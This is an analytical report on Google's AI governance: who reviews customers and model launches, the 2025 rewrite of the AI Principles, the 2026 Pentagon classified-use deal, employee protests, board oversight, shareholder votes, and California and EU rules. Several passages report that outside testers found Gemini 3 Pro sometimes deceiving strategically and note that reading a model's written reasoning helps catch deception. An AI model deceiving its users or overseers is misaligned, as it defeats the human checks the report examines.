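These bodies mostly don't control who may use Google's AI. The bodies at Google DeepMind judge models, while Google Cloud signs the contracts with customers. Cloud has its own reviewers, but they concentrate on custom work, so a government that buys a standard product may face few questions about how it plans to use it. In 2026, Google employees protested against contracts with US defence and immigration agencies. There is no public sign that the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) or any other named body reviewed those contracts.

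### Approving a model and approving a customer

Launch reviewers ask what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. Whoever approves a customer has to ask what the customer wants the model for and whether Google could detect other uses. For example, if Gemini summarises long documents very well and passes all its safety tests, a hospital could use it to summarise patients' notes, and a secret police force could use it to summarise informers' reports on dissidents. Testing the model more thoroughly would not help Google choose between these customers.

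Google Cloud has long reviewed products and custom deals separately, with a committee for each. Frey (2020) explained in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* that it reviewed custom deals well before anyone signed a contract. Because reviewers had already assessed the generally available products, they could spend their time on deals with unusual uses. An undated Google Cloud page describes much the same division.

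This saves a lot of work, since Google could hardly review every small business that wants a chatbot. But the credit-scoring projects that Cloud's deal committee refused in 2020 were custom projects. A ministry that buys ordinary access to Gemini isn't asking Google to build anything, so under Frey's description the committee may have no deal to review.

The main limits on such a customer are Google's terms of service and its acceptable use policy, which forbids using Google's products for violence that can cause death or serious injury. To enforce the policy, Google has to know what the customer is doing. Several Google workers told TIME in April 2024 that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of how governments used its systems, and that it might be impossible to check whether governments were breaking the policy.

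### The 2025 rewrite of the AI Principles

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it had promised in 2018 not to pursue. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika announced new AI Principles in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*.

| Subject | 2018 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No technology whose principal purpose is to injure people | No specific exclusion |
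| Surveillance | No technology that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific exclusion |
| Overall harm | No technology likely to cause it, unless the benefits substantially outweigh a material risk | Likely benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Work should stay consistent with widely accepted principles |

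The new version also promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and other bodies, such as the G7, had since published their own standards. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and "supports national security". They added that Google still had product policies and terms of use, which prohibit illegal uses, among other things.

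The post did not mention the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about their removal, a spokesperson referred the agency to the post. Fortune also noted that Sundar Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. Senator Markey's office called the replacement wording vague in a letter to Google.

### What reviewers lost

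Suppose an allied government asks Google to build software that finds vehicles in drone footage so that its forces can strike them. Under the 2018 rules, a reviewer who concluded that the software's principal purpose was to injure people, or to help others do so, could reject the request for that reason alone, regardless of the price or the justice of the ally's war. A reviewer today has to weigh the lives the software might save against the lives it might take by mistake, and colleagues in sales can dispute both estimates.

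Hassabis defended the change in an interview, saying "nothing's changed about our principles" because they had always been about weighing benefits against harm. He is partly right, since the 2018 objectives did include that test, but a project could pass it and still be on the list of exclusions. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in 2026, replied that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later.

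But the old list was narrower than some of its defenders imply. Injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model such as Gemini, and TIME pointed out that the 2018 Principles did not rule out selling AI to militaries. The rewrite probably affected custom weapons work more than sales of standard products.

According to Hassabis and Manyika, Google also considers whether a project needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on widely available technology. The 2018 Principles had a similar test, which is reasonable because Google is more responsible for a system it designed for one army than for a tool anyone can buy. But as general-purpose models improve, customers can do more with them without ordering custom work, so a growing share of military projects could count as using widely available technology and get less attention.

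### The DeepMind staff letter of 2024

DeepMind staff had raised this problem before the rewrite. Nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024, according to TIME, which reviewed a copy and spoke to five people who knew about it. They worried that Google Cloud was selling DeepMind's technology to militaries. They linked to reports about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, but emphasised that their concern was not about any particular conflict.

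The signatories asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were Google Cloud customers, to end military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a new governance body to prevent such use in future. They evidently did not think the RSC, which had been meeting for years, was preventing it.

Lila Ibrahim, who co-chaired the RSC according to later company pages, answered at a staff meeting in June. According to notes of the meeting, she said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Cloud customers were legally bound by Google's terms. Her answer left customers' use of the AI to Cloud's contracts. Google also told TIME that Nimbus was for ministries' work on its commercial cloud and was not aimed at classified or military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Four people said that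 by August Google had met none of the three requests.

DeepMind's founders once expected more control over how their technology was used. When Google bought the company in 2014, they obtained a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. They also hoped an independent ethics board would govern its uses. The board met only once, TIME reported, and Google's AI Principles soon took its place.

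### One refusal and one agreement in 2026

In early 2026 Google withdrew from one Pentagon project and agreed to another. The first was a $100 million prize contest to build technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google's entry was among the successful submissions, but on 11 February the company told the government it was dropping out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an ethics review, according to internal records. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", and that a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective. It is unclear which body carried out the review, or whether it could have forced the withdrawal.

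On 27 April, Google amended an existing Pentagon contract to allow the use of its AI in classified work (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The terms, first reported by The Information, let the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Both sides agreed that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were not acceptable uses "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

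Legal experts consulted for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) did not think the limits on surveillance and weapons were enforceable. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do.

Changing a model's filters for one customer could undo part of its launch review, since reviewers may have approved the model partly because of those filters. Google has not said whether such a change would require a new approval.

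Turner also thinks a classified network cut off from Google would probably have nobody trained to read the model's written reasoning, which is one of the better ways to catch a model deceiving its users. He was partly guessing about how the military would run the model. Google's statement describes access through an API, "including on Google infrastructure", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, so it is unclear how much Google's own staff can see.

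### How employees and managers responded

On the day of the signing, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject the deal. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wanted Google to refuse all classified work, which they wrote was "the only way to guarantee" that the company would not become associated with harmful uses (quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*).

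Kent Walker, who heads global affairs, defended the agreement in a memo the next day. He wrote that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. An unnamed Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that managers had never clearly told staff about the negotiations or the contract.

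In May, UK staff asked Google to recognise two unions and sought to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). A Google director resigned over the contracts in June, according to Collins's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned in October. She told Biddle, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people.

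### Turner's campaign

Turner has published the most detailed account from inside the company. He wrote it after his campaign had failed, and he acknowledges that outsiders can't check his descriptions of private exchanges.

Turner began with the Department of Homeland Security, after its officers killed at least two people in January 2026. The department's published AI inventory listed Google as a supplier of generative AI. In February, Turner emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, urging them to stop working with the department, particularly its immigration enforcement agency, ICE. He says none of them replied. By his account, Google responds to such complaints by saying that immigration agents are only using commercially available cloud services. Google draws the same distinction between standard and bespoke work in its Principles, but Turner rejects it because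 he objects to the customer.

He then wrote a 25-page proposal for reviewing government contracts. It set two fixed limits: people must keep control over each use of force, and nobody may use Google's AI to profile individuals in bulk data unless they are already under investigation. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Cloud, would advise the chief scientist and Pichai. Members could not judge their own deals, and a review could delay a contract by no more than ten days. Any override by Pichai would appear in a yearly report to Google's AI staff.

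Turner says Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. He met some of their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but expected an answer to take months, and he had received no assessment when Google signed the Pentagon agreement. By his account, a plan for deciding who may use Google's AI went to the laboratory's policy staff rather than to the RSC. This is only indirect evidence that the RSC does not make such decisions, but it fits the company's descriptions of the RSC, which mention research, projects and collaborations but not Cloud's customers.

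### Can reviewers refuse a valuable customer without fixed limits?

Critics of the rewrite think these bodies can't control who uses Google's AI. They argue that the benefits of a large contract are easy to describe, and that reviewers who can appeal only to a balance of benefits and risks will struggle to resist executives who want to sign. Turner adds that Google can't weigh benefits against harms if the customer's uses are secret, because nobody can assess "any lawful government purpose" without knowing which purposes the government has in mind.

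Google's withdrawal from the drone contest, a year after it dropped its weapons pledge, is the best evidence against the critics. But the contest's purpose was clear, and eleven weeks later Google signed a much broader agreement with the same customer. The case suggests that reviewers can still object to an obvious weapon. It gives less reason to think they could stop a general-purpose sale, where any weapons use would emerge only after the contract was signed.

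Google's managers could fairly argue that a refusal might have protected nobody, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and the Pentagon could have used their models instead. Refusing could also be expensive. When Anthropic insisted on explicit limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. A federal judge blocked the label's enforcement and called it "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's case shows that a company with fixed limits can turn down even the Pentagon, but the decision came from its leaders, who were willing to go to court over it.

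## Can anyone outside management check these bodies?

Alphabet's board can overrule or replace Sundar Pichai, so it could stop a Gemini launch, but it isn't known to have stopped one. Nobody else outside Google's management has to agree before the company releases a model. Shareholders can ask for changes, outside testers can report problems, and regulators in California and the EU can impose penalties, mostly after the fact.

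### The council that lasted nine days

Google tried a standing council of outsiders once. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to discuss difficult questions under its AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the council would meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google would publish a summary of the discussions.

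The eight members came from very different fields:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher
- Dyan Gibbens, the head of Trumbull, a company that works on automation for the energy and defence industries
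- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- De Kai, a researcher in language processing and machine learning

The council's role was purely advisory. Google wanted "diverse perspectives to inform our work", and MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* described plans for reports that would give feedback on the company's AI projects. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* reported that the council would have intervened in another controversy like Project Maven, but Google's announcement gave it no power to do so.

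Fortune (2019) reported that on 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling for James's removal because of views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed it, according to Common Dreams (2019). The signatories argued that AI's harms tend to fall on people who already face discrimination, so appointing someone they saw as hostile to those people would defeat the council's purpose. Google could argue that a council advising a company with billions of users should include conservatives. Gibbens was also a contentious choice, less than a year after the Maven protests.

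Acquisti resigned, saying the council was not the right forum for him. On 4 April Google added to its announcement that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company was "going back to the drawing board". The council had probably not met.

Google could have replaced one member and kept the other seven, or appointed a new council once the argument had died down. It did not have to do either, because it had created the council alone and given its members no fixed rights. The employees' petition had more effect on Google in four days than the council ever did, but it was about who would give advice, not whether Google would have to follow it.

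In its note, Google promised to "find different ways of getting outside opinions". It does not appear to have set up another standing council of outsiders, but it has consulted specialists on particular projects. For example, BSR carried out a human rights assessment of the Celebrity Recognition API. This may well have done more good than four council meetings a year, since BSR's advice led to specific limits on the product. But Google chooses which projects consultants review, so they may never hear about others they would object to.

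### The AGI Futures Council and the board

The AGI Futures Council is the closest successor in subject matter, but its members are senior Google managers and Alphabet directors. Google lists the council's topics as spreading the benefits of AGI widely, technical safety and security, ambitious scientific projects, and national and international standards. The council makes recommendations to the board and management, so its members are partly advising themselves. It could still be useful, because directors who discuss AGI regularly will probably ask better questions when a difficult case reaches the board. But those directors hear about the risks alongside the managers they are supposed to oversee.

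The full board has much more power. It has ten members, seven of them independent by Alphabet's standards. The other three are Pichai and Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the directors can hire outside advisers at the company's expense without management's consent. If they doubted the results of a Gemini safety test, they could pay someone else to repeat it, but they would still need management to provide the model.

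None of Alphabet's board committees specialises in AI. The company told shareholders that the full board oversees AI strategy and risk, with help from several committees. The most relevant is the Risk and Compliance Committee, which covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, "including those related to AI, as needed". Alphabet created it in October 2025. It met once that year, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings.

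The same analysis lists the committee's members as Roger Ferguson, who chairs it, Martin Chávez and Robin Washington. These three also make up the Audit Committee, which met 13 times in 2025, so the new committee added to the same directors' work. The board argues against a special AI committee partly by citing its own "unparalleled technical and scientific depth". But two of its most distinguished scientists, the computer scientist John Hennessy and the biochemist Frances Arnold, sit on the nominations and corporate governance committee rather than the one that covers AI risk.

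The Risk and Compliance Committee came out of a shareholder lawsuit, not a debate about AI. The shareholders sued on Alphabet's behalf, alleging that its directors had allowed anticompetitive behaviour in advertising, search and Google Play. To settle, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to divide oversight of regulatory risk between two committees, according to the *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) from SHARE, a Canadian association that represents investors with social aims. SHARE also pointed out that when Alphabet rewrote the committees' charters that October, it removed the Audit Committee's duty to oversee civil and human rights, in place since 2020.

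### What shareholders asked for in 2026

SHARE submitted Proposal 12 at Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026, on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. It wanted the Audit Committee's charter to include formal oversight of AI and its risks to human rights. It cited a survey in which 63% of the S&P 100, a group of very large US companies, had assigned AI oversight to a specific committee. SHARE also asked whether the board had known about the 2025 decision to drop the AI Principles' exclusions on weapons and surveillance.

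Alphabet replied that AI affects almost every kind of risk the company faces, and that broad charters let its committees be "nimble and flexible". No single committee could handle everything Google does with AI, but a charter can name one to take the lead without stopping the others from discussing the subject. Under the current arrangement, an outsider cannot tell which directors should have asked about the weapons exclusion before Google removed it.

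Two other proposals asked for reports. Vancity Investment Management wanted an outside assessment of how Google could reduce false information from its AI, and the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, wanted a yearly report on the risks of misusing data to train AI. The board opposed both, partly because it thought Google already published enough.

All three proposals failed by wide margins. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to insiders, while Class A shares carry one vote and Class C shares carry none. Page holds 27.4% of the voting power and Brin 25.3%, so the two can decide any ordinary vote if they agree.

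| Proposal | Support | Estimated support without Class B shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Outside assessment of AI misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Report on data used for AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| One vote for every share | 31.10% | 95.9% |

The last column comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, so the analysis assumes that every Class B share voted as the board recommended and removes those votes. For example, the proposal on AI oversight got 461 million of about 12.37 billion votes. Without the 8.36 billion Class B votes, about 4.01 billion remain, and 461 million is 11.5% of that.

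On these estimates, the founders' shares guaranteed that the three AI proposals would fail, but all three would have failed without those shares too. Most outside investors either accepted the board's arguments or did not think the problem serious enough to vote against a company whose profits had just risen 32%. They were much less happy with the voting structure.

The founders' control probably matters more in the election of directors. An independent director who wanted to delay Gemini would need at least Page and Brin's tolerance to stay on the board for long. In April, two months before the vote, Brin was telling employees to move faster. He may also care about safety, but he is unlikely to want directors who slow things down.

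Other kinds of pressure have had more visible results than shareholder votes. The antitrust lawsuit changed the structure of the board's committees, which no shareholder proposal has done. According to Vancity's statement in the proxy materials, Google also removed Gemma, one of its smaller models, from its AI Studio platform in October 2025, after a US senator alleged that the model had invented serious criminal accusations against her. The removal covered only one platform and the complainant was unusually powerful, but this is one of the few known cases in which Google withdrew a model after an outsider objected.

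### What California and the EU require

Since January 2026, Google has also had legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law's strictest rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Google far exceeds the revenue threshold, and its largest Gemini models almost certainly exceed the computing threshold.

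As enacted, SB 53 requires such a company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, how it uses outside evaluators, and what internal governance ensures staff follow the rules. The company does not have to name the people involved, so Google could probably comply without disclosing who sits on the Launch Review forum.

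SB 53 has stricter timing requirements. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before publishing the model card, and doing the same today could break the law. Google must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and send the office regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

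The law's protections for employees may prove to be its most useful part for reviewers. A large developer must give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report a serious danger, and must share these reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. This would make it harder for a manager to keep such a warning from the board. However, the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The RESIN members who thought Bard was unready in 2023 would probably not have qualified for these protections, because bad advice and biased answers rarely do that much harm in one incident.

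California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Alphabet's net income in 2025 was $132.2 billion, or about $1 million every four minutes. The fine would matter to Google mainly because of the publicity and the documents that might come out in court.

The EU's penalties are much larger. Its AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Google signed the code, though Kent Walker warned that the Act and the code might slow the development of AI in Europe. For the most capable models, the code's safety and security chapter asks a company to:

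- give the EU's AI Office its safety framework, and a report on each model that explains why the risks are acceptable;
- assign clear responsibility for these risks at every level of the organisation;
- use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no qualified evaluator can be found;
- report serious incidents.

Most of this material goes to the AI Office and not to the public, so EU officials may already know more than Google's shareholders about who approves a Gemini model.

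The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, that would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue of $402.8 billion. The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine the provider if it refuses. These powers were due to start in August 2026. They come closer to a veto than any other power held outside Alphabet, although the Commission would normally use them on a model already on the market.

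Google's recent documents look partly like a response to these rules. Google added a governance section to version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, and the title of its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, which covers "safety and security", resembles that of the EU code's chapter. If the resemblance is deliberate, regulation has already led Google to document more than it used to. But the governance section still does not identify who accepts the remaining risk.

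### Outside testers and ratings

Google lets outsiders test its models. For Gemini 3, it gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and got assessments from the private evaluators Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google does not explain in its progress report what each one tested, how long they had, or whether any could publish without its permission.

The testing had some value as a check. Google published the outside testers' finding that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes deceived strategically, a result that a company might have been tempted to leave out. But Google's own experts decided how much the reported problems mattered.

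Testers like Apollo also examine the model, not the people who approve it. Apollo can run an experiment to find out whether Gemini deceives users, but it cannot learn from that experiment whether a member of the Launch Review forum objected to the release, or what happened to the objection.

Google's main competitors have recently gone further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

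Google does not appear to have announced anything similar. Neither competitor gave its assessors a veto over launches, and both could presumably end the arrangements, as Google ended ATEAC. Even so, an assessor who works inside a company for months may learn how the company really makes decisions. At Google, an assessor could ask how many models the forum had sent back, or whether the AI responsibility team still saw early versions of Gemini after moving to global affairs.

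Some of the necessary records seem to exist. When Alphabet opposed the proposal on training data, it told shareholders that it kept a "comprehensive, and auditable system of record" for all its AI models and applications, including the sources of their data. Alphabet did not offer to let outsiders audit this system, which may not include reviewers' arguments. But if Alphabet can trace the data behind every model, it could presumably also record who approved each one.

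Independent ratings cover more companies in less depth. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. A panel of experts grades each company in six areas, including governance and accountability, using public documents and the company's answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind got a C overall, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+.

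The difference is small, and a grade like this depends heavily on what a company discloses. If the Launch Review forum had secretly blocked three models in 2025, the panel could not have given Google credit for it. Google could probably improve its grade by publishing how the forum works, without changing any decisions. This makes the index a weaker measure of safety, but it also gives Google a reason to be more open.

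### Hassabis's proposal for an outside referee

On 14 July 2026, three weeks before Google announced that he would give up running Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis called for a US-led body that no AI company would control. It would vet the most advanced AI models and could slow the whole industry down if the risks became serious, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis says this is urgent because he thinks AGI is probably only a few years away.

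He republished the essay in September through the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI that opened on the 16th. Shane Legg, who leads the AGI Safety Council, is its managing editor and runs it with Hassabis and James Manyika, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026). Its first essays covered economic policy and the case for keeping a model's written reasoning readable so that people can check it for signs of deception. The institute plans to include outside researchers and expects its contributors to disagree. It may influence how Google thinks, but it does not review products.

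The proposed standards body would review frontier models up to 30 days before release, using common tests. In *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. Participation would be voluntary at first and compulsory later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next*.

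Hassabis's plan addresses competitive pressure, a problem that Google's internal reviewers could never solve. In 2023 Google's leaders were willing to take more risk with Bard because OpenAI had already released ChatGPT. A reviewer inside one company can only ask that company to wait, and its executives will reasonably reply that a competitor won't. A body that could slow every major developer at once would remove much of that excuse, at least among the companies it covered.

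It is less clear how independent the body would be. The AI industry would pay for it, as brokerage firms pay for FINRA, and would also employ many of the people qualified to work there. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the essay, describes the body as part of the US government, which FINRA is not. A government agency would depend less on the industry but be more exposed to political pressure, including from departments that want to use the models.

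An American body could slow Google, OpenAI and Anthropic while Chinese developers carried on, unless the American and Chinese governments agreed to common rules. Manyika seemed to see this difficulty when the institute opened, telling Curi that he did not know how anyone could approach safety one country at a time.

Google could try the first, voluntary stage without waiting for Congress. It could give an outside group 30 days with the next Gemini model and promise to publish the group's recommendation, even if that was to delay the launch.
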